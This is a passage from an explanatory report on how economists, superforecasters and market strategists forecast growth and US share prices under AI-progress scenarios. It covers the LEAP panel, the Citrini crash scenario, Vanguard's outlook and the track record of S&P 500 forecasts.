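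The richest tenth of households last owned 80% of US wealth in 1939. Superforecasters expected a smaller increase, to 75% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. If economists are right that wealth will become more concentrated, spending by the people who own most of the shares may grow faster than the economy. Under the Ramsey rule, that would raise the discount rate by more than the growth forecasts alone imply.

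### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people can forecast different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or because they disagree about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to measure which kind of disagreement matters more. They fitted a probability distribution to each participant's forecasts and then split the total variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into parts:

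Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Here Y is growth, R is the scenario and I is the forecaster. From left to right, the terms measure how uncertain each forecaster is within a scenario, how much forecasters disagree about growth in the same scenario, and how much average growth differs between scenarios.

The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a probability of 40%, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a probability of 10%, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it does not. Both are fairly sure of their growth forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects about 2.8%.

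Pooling the two, the probability of rapid progress is 25%. Average growth is 7.6% with it and 2.24% without it. (A counts for more in the rapid average, having given that scenario a higher probability.) The gap between the scenarios contributes

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.4

out of a total variance of about 6.0, or 89%. Each forecaster's uncertainty within the scenarios contributes 8%, and their disagreement about growth in the same scenario contributes 3%. For these two, almost everything depends on whether rapid progress happens.

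For the real economists, by contrast, 78.7% of the variance in forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty within the scenarios. Another 16.1% came from disagreement about growth in the same scenario, and only about 5% came from differences between scenarios. Within that 5%, disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounted for just 0.3% of the total variance. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of advanced AI, contrary to Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about AI itself.

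Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their growth forecasts can still be similar if they expect similar growth in every scenario. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because the survey asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so some disagreement about AI may count as disagreement about the economy. The researchers acknowledge that two people may also imagine AI of different ability when they read the same description. They consider the effect small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

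### Later forecasts from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel that began in June 2025 and polls its members monthly. It includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute) lists technology companies' valuations among the panel's subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts to disagreement between them and half to their own uncertainty. Disagreement accounts for a larger share of the variation there than in Karger and colleagues' growth forecasts, but most of LEAP's early questions were about what AI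 would do and how widely people would use it.

In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample. The median growth forecast to 2030 was still 2.5% overall and was 3.0% in the rapid scenario, slightly below the original 3.3%. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different people, but it fits the finding that economists' views about AI progress have little influence on their growth forecasts.

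The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters' median date was 2047.

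Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Yet in February the median LEAP expert had also given a 20% chance to the rapid scenario, which includes capable robots, by the end of 2030. The wording may explain the difference, because a panel can choose "rapid" as the best match for a world that falls short of the description, while AGI as defined requires success in every occupation.

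The same survey wave asked how AI would compare with past technologies by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be at least as important as agriculture, which is close to the original meaning of transformative AI, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, both groups had raised their estimates, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. On one test of software skill, AI had almost reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecast before the survey closed.

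Growth forecasts have changed less. LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered all advanced economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For emerging and developing economies, the forecast was close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off poor countries' usual route out of poverty. The 5% forecast for advanced economies is well above the 3.5% forecast by the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, but most LEAP experts are not economists, and in February they had already forecast 5% for the United States.

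### Could growth reach 30% a year?

McCluskey thinks many of these forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten. He no longer had his answers to Karger and colleagues' survey, but in LEAP's February version he gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%. His median forecast for US growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year, with a range from 11% to 85%. Growth of 32% a year would make the economy more than 250 times larger in twenty years, compared with about two-thirds larger at 2.5%.

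He accepts that slow adoption may explain most of his disagreement with other participants about 2030. For later decades, he rejects treating AI's abilities and its adoption as separate questions. New companies staffed mostly by AI could replace existing ones that were slow to change, and hiring would no longer limit how fast the new companies grew. He argues that human-level AI would enlarge the economy in the same way as very rapid population growth.

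Karger and colleagues report that some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because no economy has had machines that could replace most workers. Physical limits are a stronger objection, because power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Even McCluskey, who thinks manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year, expects the rate at which factories can make robots to limit growth.

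He also suspects that participants relied too much on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues consider this possible, because the survey showed a chart of historical data beside each question. They add that their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

Published medians don't reflect forecasts like McCluskey's 32% growth. If 34 other superforecasters each expected 2.5%, his forecast would raise the mean to 3.3% but leave the median at 2.5%.

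## What do forecasters expect of share prices under AI scenarios?

Forecasters have rarely predicted share prices under slow or fast AI progress, because hardly anyone has asked them to. Karger and colleagues asked their participants fourteen long-run questions, on subjects including economic growth, life satisfaction and AI's electricity use, but none about share prices. Their five short-term questions included one about the leading AI company's revenue, but none about its value.

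Public forecasting sites have asked about AI and about shares, but mostly in separate questions. In a Metaculus contest, 1,400 people forecast the S&P 500 under weak and strong job growth, rather than under AI scenarios. In Metaculus' *What will be the combined weight (%) of AI companies*, 842 people forecast how much of the index AI companies would make up, without assuming anything about AI progress. On Good Judgment Open, a similar site, dockterx (2025) asked when the S&P 500 would close at least 30% below its record high, and mentioned the AI race only as background.

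One Metaculus question, *If the first AGI is developed by a publicly traded company*, links AI to share prices. In November 2024, 47 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the company's shares would do at least 1.5 times as well as the world market over a period ending two months before AGI arrives. The forecast therefore depends on whether investors would identify the company before AGI arrives. The group is small, and its forecast covers only that company, whose shares could do that well while most others fell.

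### What AI companies will be worth per employee

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a forecast of share values in November and December 2025, when it asked the LEAP panel what the top AI companies would be worth per employee. The figure was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected it to reach $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, or growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that.

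The panel was much less sure than those medians suggest. For 2026 alone, the median expert saw a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The median expert thus gave the companies a one-in-four chance of passing, within about a year, the value the panel expected for 2030.

Value per employee can also rise without any gain for shareholders. It would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million if the companies' total value stayed the same and 29% of their staff left, or if they hired 50% more people and their total value more than doubled. The panel did not forecast total value separately for this question, and its forecasts are unconditional, so we cannot tell from them how the panelists thought faster AI progress would affect valuations.

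In their written explanations, some panelists attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. The same panel underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Whether that result should have raised the valuation forecasts depends on which of the two explanations is right.

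The panel also forecast when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the average at the top AI companies. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Companies that small would probably be new and privately held, so much of their value would go to people other than today's shareholders.

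### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the most widely read account of a crash caused by AI, opens by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction". Written as a memo from June 2028, it imagines that the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak and unemployment has reached 10.2%.

In the story, AI agents first replace office workers, profits rise, and the index comes close to 8,000 in October 2026. But companies can then build their own software, or threaten to, which forces software suppliers to cut prices. Suppliers that charge per user also lose revenue whenever a customer lays off staff. The suppliers respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI. Meanwhile, consumers' AI agents compare every price and avoid every fee, which ruins delivery apps and hurts insurers and card companies.

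In the memo, white-collar workers make up half of US employment and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending. As they lose their jobs or take worse ones, they spend less. Companies that sell to them automate further to protect their profits, and the cycle repeats. Software companies then default on their loans, and doubts arise about the workers' mortgages.

Citrini Research argues that companies would keep spending on AI in this recession, unlike in an ordinary one, because AI replaces a larger expense. In its scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI budget quadruples. Nvidia therefore continues to report record revenue while the index falls. The yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3% to 3.2% because bond investors expect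 weak spending, so anyone waiting for interest rates to rise as a sign of transformative AI would miss it.

The memo's weak point is what happens to the money that workers lose. In its example they lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million to the company's owners, or to its customers if it cuts prices. The recipients can all spend or invest it. Total demand collapses only if they spend far less of it than the workers would have, or if defaults stop banks from lending. Either could happen, particularly if the money goes to people who are already rich, but the memo assumes this without showing it. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected nothing like the collapse the memo describes. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, their median forecast for 2030 unemployment was between 5% and 6% in every scenario,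 including the rapid one.

Investors still took the memo seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed it for that week's fall in the market. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, which makes its money by trading with investors, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight based on current economic data. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's prediction market gives Bitcoin only a 20% chance of hitting $100k* (2026) put the S&P 500 at 7,822 in October 2026, which is about 2% below the level in the memo's story. The close match is weak evidence for the rest of the story, since anyone who was simply optimistic about AI would also have predicted a rise.

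Traders can bet on the scenario at Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. The price implied a chance of about 10% at first and more than 30% in March 2026, after over $14 million of trading. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* showed it at 31% in June. The contract pays if any three of these occur before July 2028:

- unemployment above 10%
- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 from its level when the contract began
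- a fall of more than 10% in a year in home values in any one of six large cities
- a labor share of national income below 50%
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier

AI does not appear on the list. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 brought a stock market crash, a collapse in house prices and falling consumer prices, so the contract would pay out in a similar crisis even if AI had nothing to do with it. The contract could also pay out without any fall in share prices. Its price is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI will cause a crash.

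### What finance experts think AI will do to employers

The memo also prompted the Kent Clark Center poll described above, which asked whether an AI-driven productivity boom would substantially reduce the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Most of the weighted vote was uncertain, and 29% disagreed, 8 percentage points of that strongly.

The comments the Clark Center published are more informative than the votes. John Campbell of Harvard thinks these companies will lose value only if AI destroys their "franchise value", meaning whatever lets them earn more than their competitors would. If they keep it, they can cut jobs without harming their shareholders. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia expects some of them to lose value but their combined value to rise, because they will get more done and pay less in wages. Haoxiang Zhu of MIT thinks even the companies that survive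 probably won't be able to charge as much as before.

Darrell Duffie of Stanford separates companies that buy white-collar work from companies that sell it. If AI could check contracts, a bank that needs them checked would save money, but a law firm that charges for checking them might lose the business. Both employ many white-collar workers, so the panel's question groups together companies that AI could affect in opposite ways. Loretta Mester of Wharton agreed that valuations would fall if companies with many white-collar workers adapt more slowly than newer ones.

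Robert Stambaugh, also of Wharton, objected that nobody should expect current valuations to fall substantially for any reason if the market is efficient. He is right about the unconditional forecast, but the question was conditional on a boom, and someone who believes in efficient markets can still predict a large fall in that case. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without the boom and $60 with it, and investors put the chance of the boom at 30%. Ignoring discounting, the share costs $88. Its price falls by 32% if the boom arrives and rises by 14% if investors rule it out, so the expected change is zero.

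### Vanguard's forecast of a boom with poor returns

Investment companies publish forecasts of share returns, and some connect them to AI. The fund manager Vanguard (2025) gave the US economy up to a 60% chance of reaching 3% growth in the coming years, a rate well above most official forecasts. It gave a 25% to 30% chance that AI disappoints and growth stays low. Yet it expected US shares to return only 4% to 5% a year on average over the next five to ten years.

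These are returns before subtracting inflation. If the economy grows by 3% a year and prices rise by 2%, output measured in dollars grows by about 5%. Shareholders would earn about 5% or slightly less, even with dividends included.

Vanguard gives two reasons why a boom could come with poor returns. Share prices already reflect expectations of very high profits at the large technology companies, and investors usually underestimate how much the leaders will lose to new competitors. The companies building AI systems and the equipment for them planned to invest $2.1 trillion from 2025 to 2027. Vanguard counted about $2.4 trillion in cash and expected cash flow to pay for it, which would leave little to spare if revenue fell short.

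Vanguard thought, based on earlier building booms such as those in railroads and telecommunications, that the AI boom was only 30% to 40% of the way to its peak. It accepted that technology shares could keep rising in 2026, but for the longer term it preferred high-quality US bonds, then cheaper and slower-growing US shares, then shares in other developed countries. It expected companies that use AI to eventually gain more from it than companies that sell it.

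The 4% to 5% is an average over all the outcomes Vanguard simulated, so it does not show what shares would return in the boom alone. Vanguard also has a financial interest in advising clients to hold a bit of everything, because it sells funds of every type it recommends and earns fees only while its clients stay invested. However, a company with the same interest could have published a more cheerful forecast for US shares, which many of its clients own. In November 2026, Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) again predicted strong US growth and recommended much the same investments.

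Vanguard and Citrini Research both describe scenarios in which AI succeeds but shareholders do badly. Shareholders do badly in Vanguard's scenario because competition passes the benefits of an economic boom to customers, and in Citrini's because customers have lost their jobs.

Larry Swedroe, a freelance writer, draws a more hopeful conclusion in an article for Morningstar. Using forecasts from Karger and colleagues' survey, he argues that labor's falling share of income will help the owners of capital-heavy businesses for decades. He adds that investors may not have fully priced in AI's effect on productivity, because economists expect that effect to be slow. But a delay alone would not stop investors from pricing it in, since they can discount later profits more. Swedroe does not estimate how much share prices would rise.

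### From growth forecasts to share prices

The calculation in the previous section, which made owners' income about 9% higher by the start of 2030 under rapid progress, also works for the other scenarios. It is an illustration based on the median economist's forecasts, since none of the participants forecast profits or share prices:

owners' income compared with the overall forecast = ((1 + g) / 1.025)⁵ × (1 − L) / 0.457

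Here g is annual growth in the scenario and L is labor's share. In the overall forecast, growth is 2.5% and owners receive 45.7% of output.

| | Output | Owners' share | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.4% lower | 45.0% | 3.9% lower |
| Moderate | 0.5% higher | 46.0% | 1.1% higher |
| Rapid | 4.0% higher | 48.0% | 9.2% higher |

The result for the rapid scenario does not depend much on the exact labor shares. If labor's share fell from 55% to 53% instead, owners' income would be 8.6% higher.

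Profits alone could rise by more than this. Suppose they make up 15% of output in the overall forecast, and the rest of owners' income, such as rent and the replacement of equipment, grows only as fast as output. All of the 2.3 percentage points that workers lose in the rapid scenario would then go to profits, which would be about 20% higher. But AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so replacement costs might grow faster than output. Today's listed companies would also gain less if competitors displaced them. If they earned 46% of all profits instead of 50%, that would cancel a 9% increase in total profits.

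A change in the price investors pay for each dollar of profit could matter more than any of this. Suppose shares cost 25 times their dividends. In the constant-growth formula, the discount rate is then four percentage points above dividend growth. Widening that gap by less than 0.4 points would be enough to lower the multiple to 22.9 and wipe out the 9% gain. In the earlier example where growth rises to 5% and γ is 2, the multiple falls by a third, so share prices would be 27% lower despite the higher profits. If the multiple rose by a third instead, they would be 46% higher.

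An estimate based only on 2030 profits leaves out most of the value of shares, which comes from profits in later decades. In the rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 is 25% larger than in the overall forecast and owners receive 55% of it instead of 50%, so their income is about 38% higher. Suppose that investors who had accepted the overall forecast suddenly became certain of the rapid scenario. They had been discounting dividends at 7% a year and expecting them to grow by 2.5% a year. They now expect dividends to follow owners' income until 2050 and then grow by 2.5% a year.

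If the discount rate did not change, share prices would rise by about 24% on the news. But under the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises the discount rate, and raises it more when γ is higher. Share prices would then rise by about 15% with γ at 0.5 and about 7% with γ at 1, but fall by about 6% with γ at 2. A forecaster who is right about AI, growth and wages could therefore still be wrong about whether the market would rise or fall.

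These changes are modest because the economists expect little extra growth even when AI progress is rapid. They are also small compared with the uncertainty about AI companies. Forecasts of owners' income in 2030 differ by only 14% between the slow and rapid scenarios. In the LEAP survey, the upper quartile for the value of top AI companies per employee was 62% above the lower quartile, even though the forecast looked ahead only to 2026.

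## How accurate are professional forecasts of share prices?

Every December, strategists at banks and brokerages predict where the S&P 500 will close at the end of the following year. These forecasts don't assume any particular scenario, so their past errors show how much error to expect before anyone adds an AI scenario.

*Wall St. Is at It Again, Making Irrelevant Market Predictions* (Sommer, 2024) reports a comparison by Paul Hickey, of the research firm Bespoke Investment Group, between the strategists' consensus forecast and the actual result for each of the 25 years from 2000. The consensus forecast was a gain every year, averaging 8.8%. The index fell in seven of those years, and the forecasts missed by an average of 14.2 percentage points. A typical year's error could hide most of the effects in the illustration that closed the previous section, where sudden certainty about rapid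 AI progress moved share prices by between −6% and 24%.

In the second half of the twentieth century, the index rose by roughly 9% a year, not counting dividends. Someone with no view about the coming year who guessed 9% every year from 2000 to 2024 would have missed by an average of about 13.9 percentage points, slightly less than the strategists did. Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street's Year-End Forecasts* made the same comparison with another set of Bespoke's figures, and the 9% guess was more accurate there too.

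Large misses alone don't show incompetence. The index's annual changes had a standard deviation of about 18 points in those years, so even a forecaster who knew the true average change (7.3%) would have missed by about 14 points. But the strategists' forecasts were also no higher before good years than before bad ones, which does count against them. *About Those Wall Street Forecasts* (Elfenbein, 2020) found that the forecasts accounted for 0.24% of the variation in results.

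Strategists' average forecast was only about 1.5 percentage points too high, although they have a reputation for optimism and some told Sommer privately that their employers prefer a bullish outlook. The direction of the error depends on the period. Nationwide (2024), a financial company, counted 13 years out of 16 in which their forecasts were too low. Their more consistent mistake is to predict an ordinary year every time. They forecast a gain of 8% for 2018, when the index fell by 6% (Los Angeles Times, *2018 was a year to forget for stock strategists*, 2018), and a gain of 6.2% for 2023, when it rose by 24.2%.

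Elfenbein also noticed that strategists tended to forecast lower returns after better years. He suggested approximating their forecasts by subtracting a fifth of the previous year's return from 10.7%. The rule has matched their forecasts poorly since. After the fall of 19.4% in 2022, it gives a forecast of 14.6% for 2023, more than twice what the strategists predicted.

### The FactSet figure

Another widely quoted error figure comes from the data company FactSet and covers a different group of forecasters, the analysts who follow individual companies. They publish a target price for each share, and FactSet combines the median targets into one for the whole index. Butters (2025), in *Do Industry Analysts Believe the S&P 500 Will Close Above 8,000*, reports that between 2005 and 2024 this combined target was on average 5.9% too high. It was too high in 11 years and too low in nine, so the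 errors partly cancel in the average. For example, one target 25% too high and another 15% too low would average 5% too high, although the typical miss was 20%.

The 5.9% therefore measures bias, which varies with the period studied. Using month-end values, FactSet put it at 2.8% over ten years and 8.2% over twenty.

Analysts' price targets for single shares are far less accurate. CXO Advisory, a research service, summarizes a study covering 1999 to 2011 in which the targets implied returns of 22.7% a year, while the shares returned 9.3%. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 41.8%.

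### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The strategists came close in 2025, with an average target of 6,614 for an index that finished at 6,845.50. The Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin suspected that this was luck, noting in Advisor Perspectives (2025) that the consensus had missed by double digits in each of the previous eight years.

The forecasts got worse during the year. In April, as President Trump's tariffs alarmed investors, at least 15 of 20 strategists cut their targets, according to Avantis Investors' *2025 Market Forecasters' Report Card* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported an average target of 6,067 that month, with the highest 57% above the lowest. The index then recovered. In June, economists in the Philadelphia Fed's Livingston Survey expected it to end the year at 5,801.7.

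Levin put the average forecast for 2026 at a gain of 11%, and the gap between the highest and lowest targets in Bloomberg's survey was the narrowest since at least 2018. None of the 21 strategists surveyed expected a fall, according to Semafor's *Wall Street is very optimistic about 2026* (2025). The index closed at 7,297.07 on December 4, 2026, up 6.6% for the year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

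The table scores these forecasts. It also includes later Livingston forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Project Steady Rates of Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2025) and the Philadelphia Fed (2026), and a Reuters (2026) poll of 47 strategists, analysts and fund managers. The errors for 2026 use the December 4 close.

| For the end of | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast | Error |
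|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Strategists | December 2024 | 6,614 | 3% too low |
| 2025 | Company analysts | December 2024 | 6,728 | 2% too low |
| 2025 | Strategists | April 2025 | 6,067 | 11% too low |
| 2025 | Livingston economists | June 2025 | 5,802 | 15% too low |
| 2026 | Livingston economists | June 2025 | 6,210 | 15% too low |
| 2026 | Livingston economists | December 2025 | 6,990 | 4% too low |
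| 2026 | Strategists | December 2025 | about 7,600 | 4% too high |
| 2026 | Company analysts | December 2025 | 7,969 | 9% too high |
| 2026 | Reuters poll | May 2026 | 7,620 | 4% too high |
| 2026 | Livingston economists | June 2026 | 7,560 | 4% too high |

A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on the date of comparison. On October 6, when the index reached a record of 7,818, the strategists' forecasts would have been too low.

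The forecasts for 2026 look respectable only because two large errors offset each other. According to FactSet, analysts had expected the companies in the index to earn $309.22 per share. The forecasts collected in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) imply roughly $360, about 34% more than in 2025. But investors now pay about 20% less for each dollar of profit than they did at the end of 2025, which the bank Société Générale attributes to higher bond yields, a stronger dollar and higher oil prices. A strategist who had known the year's profits exactly, but assumed that investors would keep paying the same price for each dollar of profit, would have predicted a gain of 34%, which is 27 points too high.

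The average S&P 500 target for 2027 among 11 brokerages is 8,591, or 17% above the index at the time, according to Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026). None of the brokerages predicts a fall.

### Overconfidence

Forecasters who can't predict next year's return can still show how uncertain they are by giving a range. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) tested how well chief financial officers do this, using more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the next year, collected over about ten years. Each officer gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. Returns should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time.

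Such ranges are narrow. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, a range has to extend 23 points on each side of the average to capture 80% of them. A range that extends about 8 points on each side captures 36%.

The finance chiefs did worst when markets were most uncertain, and those who were overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own companies' projects too. However, everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to only about forty tests. Many of these tests cover overlapping periods, so a single crash could distort the results of several. Finance chiefs are also not professional market forecasters.

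Forecasting sites collect probabilities directly. At one point during 2026, the crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open's *What will be the change in the value of the S&P 500* (2025) gave a 13% chance of a fall over the year, and the middle 80% of its probability lay between changes of about −3% and 22%. This is more useful than a single target because it includes the possibility of a loss.

### Extrapolation

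*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares six surveys of investors' expectations from 1963 to 2011. Respondents expected high returns when shares had recently risen and were expensive. Their answers seem to have reflected what they believed, since money flowed into share funds at the same times.

The constant-growth formula implies that when a share's price rises and nothing else changes, its expected return falls. If a share costs $100, will pay a dividend of $4 next year and has dividends growing by 3% a year, a buyer can expect to earn 7% a year. If the price jumps to $125, the dividend is 3.2% of the price and the expected return drops to 6.2%. Greenwood and Shleifer found that investors' stated expectations moved in the opposite direction from the returns that standard models predicted. This is a problem for anyone who treats share prices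 as a sober estimate of future profits, because a rise that starts with good news about AI could lead investors to expect higher returns and push prices up further.

NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) describes how Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma looked for errors that investors could have avoided. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 1970 to 2005, then had it forecast each year to 2023 using only what was known at the time, including thousands of economic series and about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. The model could depart from a survey's forecast only if doing so had made forecasts more accurate in the period just before.

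The model's forecasts of company earnings were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. Its forecasts of one-year share returns were 26% to 35% more accurate than those from surveys of individual investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters. In the 2008 crisis, people relied mostly on recent trends and paid little attention to warning signs in credit markets. An investor who held shares only when the model predicted they would beat safe government bills would have earned 4.6% a year more than a standard portfolio.

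So some errors seem predictable, which is a problem for the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis. But the gains came mainly in turbulent periods, which were rare between 2005 and 2023. The model had no access to future data, but its designers knew about the 2008 financial crisis. Its main advantage was that it drew on a long history of earlier crises, which may help less with a technology that has no close precedent.

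### One year and ten years

In an efficient market, the only gain that investors can dependably foresee is the ordinary return they require, which changes slowly and is small next to the effect of a year's news. Over longer periods, news about sentiment matters less. The average annual return over T years is approximately

D/P + g + (M_T/M_0)^(1/T) − 1

where D/P is the dividend as a share of the price, g is dividend growth, and M_0 and M_T are the price as a multiple of dividends at the start and end. With a dividend yield of 1.5% and growth of 5%, an unchanged multiple gives 6.5% a year. If the multiple falls by a fifth within one year, the investor loses 13.5%. If it falls by a fifth over ten years, the investor still earns about 4.3% a year.

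Part of this improvement comes from averaging. If each year's return is independent, with a standard deviation of 18 points, the ten-year average has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so even forecasters with no skill will miss it by less than they miss a single year's return. The final price is still very uncertain. At 7% a year, $100 grows to $197 in ten years, but it grows to only $114 if the annual return is 5.7 points lower, and to $331 if it is 5.7 points higher.

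Real skill has to come from spotting when shares are cheap or expensive. Suppose that the return investors can expect varies over time with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and moves a tenth of the way back to its average each year. A forecaster who always knew this expected return would explain about 5% of the variation in one-year returns and about 15% over ten years. Real forecasters may do worse. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2008) tested the usual signals, including dividend yields, and found that most would not have helped an investor who used them at the time.

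The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks about ten-year returns every first quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 7.0% a year for the S&P 500, the same as in 2025. With dividends included, the index lost about 1% a year from 2000 to 2009 and gained about 13.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. A forecast of 7% would have been badly wrong for each decade but close to the 6.1% a year that the index returned over the full 20 years.

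Fund managers' long-run forecasts, such as Vanguard's 4% to 5% a year, rely more heavily on current valuations. The best-known success of this approach came in 2000, when the Boston firm GMO correctly predicted that large US companies' shares would lose money after inflation over the next ten years. From 2013 GMO repeatedly made similar seven-year predictions, but US shares returned about 13% a year from 2014 to 2020. Such results are too few to show whether fund managers forecast better than someone who always guesses the same return, because a firm that began publishing ten-year forecasts in 2000 has had only two full, non-overlapping decades.

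## How accurate are share-price forecasts that depend on an event?

A forecast that the S&P 500 will rise by 20% if AI progress is rapid is harder to check than an ordinary year-end target, because if progress is slow, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

Forecasting sites usually ask for two forecasts, one assuming the event happens and one assuming it doesn't. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters saw a 56% chance that Google's owner, Alphabet, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024. They saw a 44% chance if Bing fell short. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other.

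The difference between the two forecasts is therefore never scored, although it is often what people most want to know. Suppose one forecaster answers 56% if Bing succeeds and 44% if it falls short, and another answers 10% and 44%. They disagree sharply about Bing's importance, but if Bing falls short they get the same score.

Unlikely conditions make the problem worse. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% probability. About 86 of every 100 forecasts that depend on events with that probability will never count, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on them.

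Forecasts of share prices under AI scenarios for 2030 have no track record yet. Forecasters have made very few, and nobody can score them until the end of that year. Even then, there will be only one closing price to score them against, and a war or a pandemic could move it more than AI does. For now, the closest evidence comes from conditional forecasts about jobs, elections and recessions.

### Weak job growth in early 2026

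The Metaculus contest mentioned earlier, co-hosted by the investment firm Bridgewater, was open to anyone. Forecasters expected the S&P 500 to close at 6,968 on March 13 if the United States added fewer than 100,000 jobs between December 2025 and February 2026, and at 7,001 otherwise. Both figures were slightly above the index's level at the end of 2025.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported a gain of 126,000 jobs in January and a loss of 92,000 in February, a net gain of 34,000. Metaculus therefore annulled the forecast of 7,001 and scored the forecast of 6,968. The index closed at 6,632.19.

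The forecast was about 5% too high. The forecasters had expected weak job growth to make a difference of only about 0.5%, and jobs had little to do with the error. War in Iran had stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed oil above $100 a barrel, and the market strategist Michael Antonelli told Newsday (2026) that "everything's just trading with crude oil at this point."

The forecasters may still have been right about how job growth affects share prices. The war would probably have hurt shares just as much if job growth had been strong. In that case the index might have closed at about 6,664, and the predicted difference of 0.5% would have been exactly right.

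A small effect would be hard to detect even with a longer record. If annual changes in the index have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, two-month changes have a standard deviation of about 7 points. To distinguish an effect of 0.5% from no effect with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need more than 3,000 two-month periods (over 500 years), half with weak job growth and half without. Larger effects are easier to detect, and so are effects that appear within hours, before other news moves the index.

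### The 2016 election

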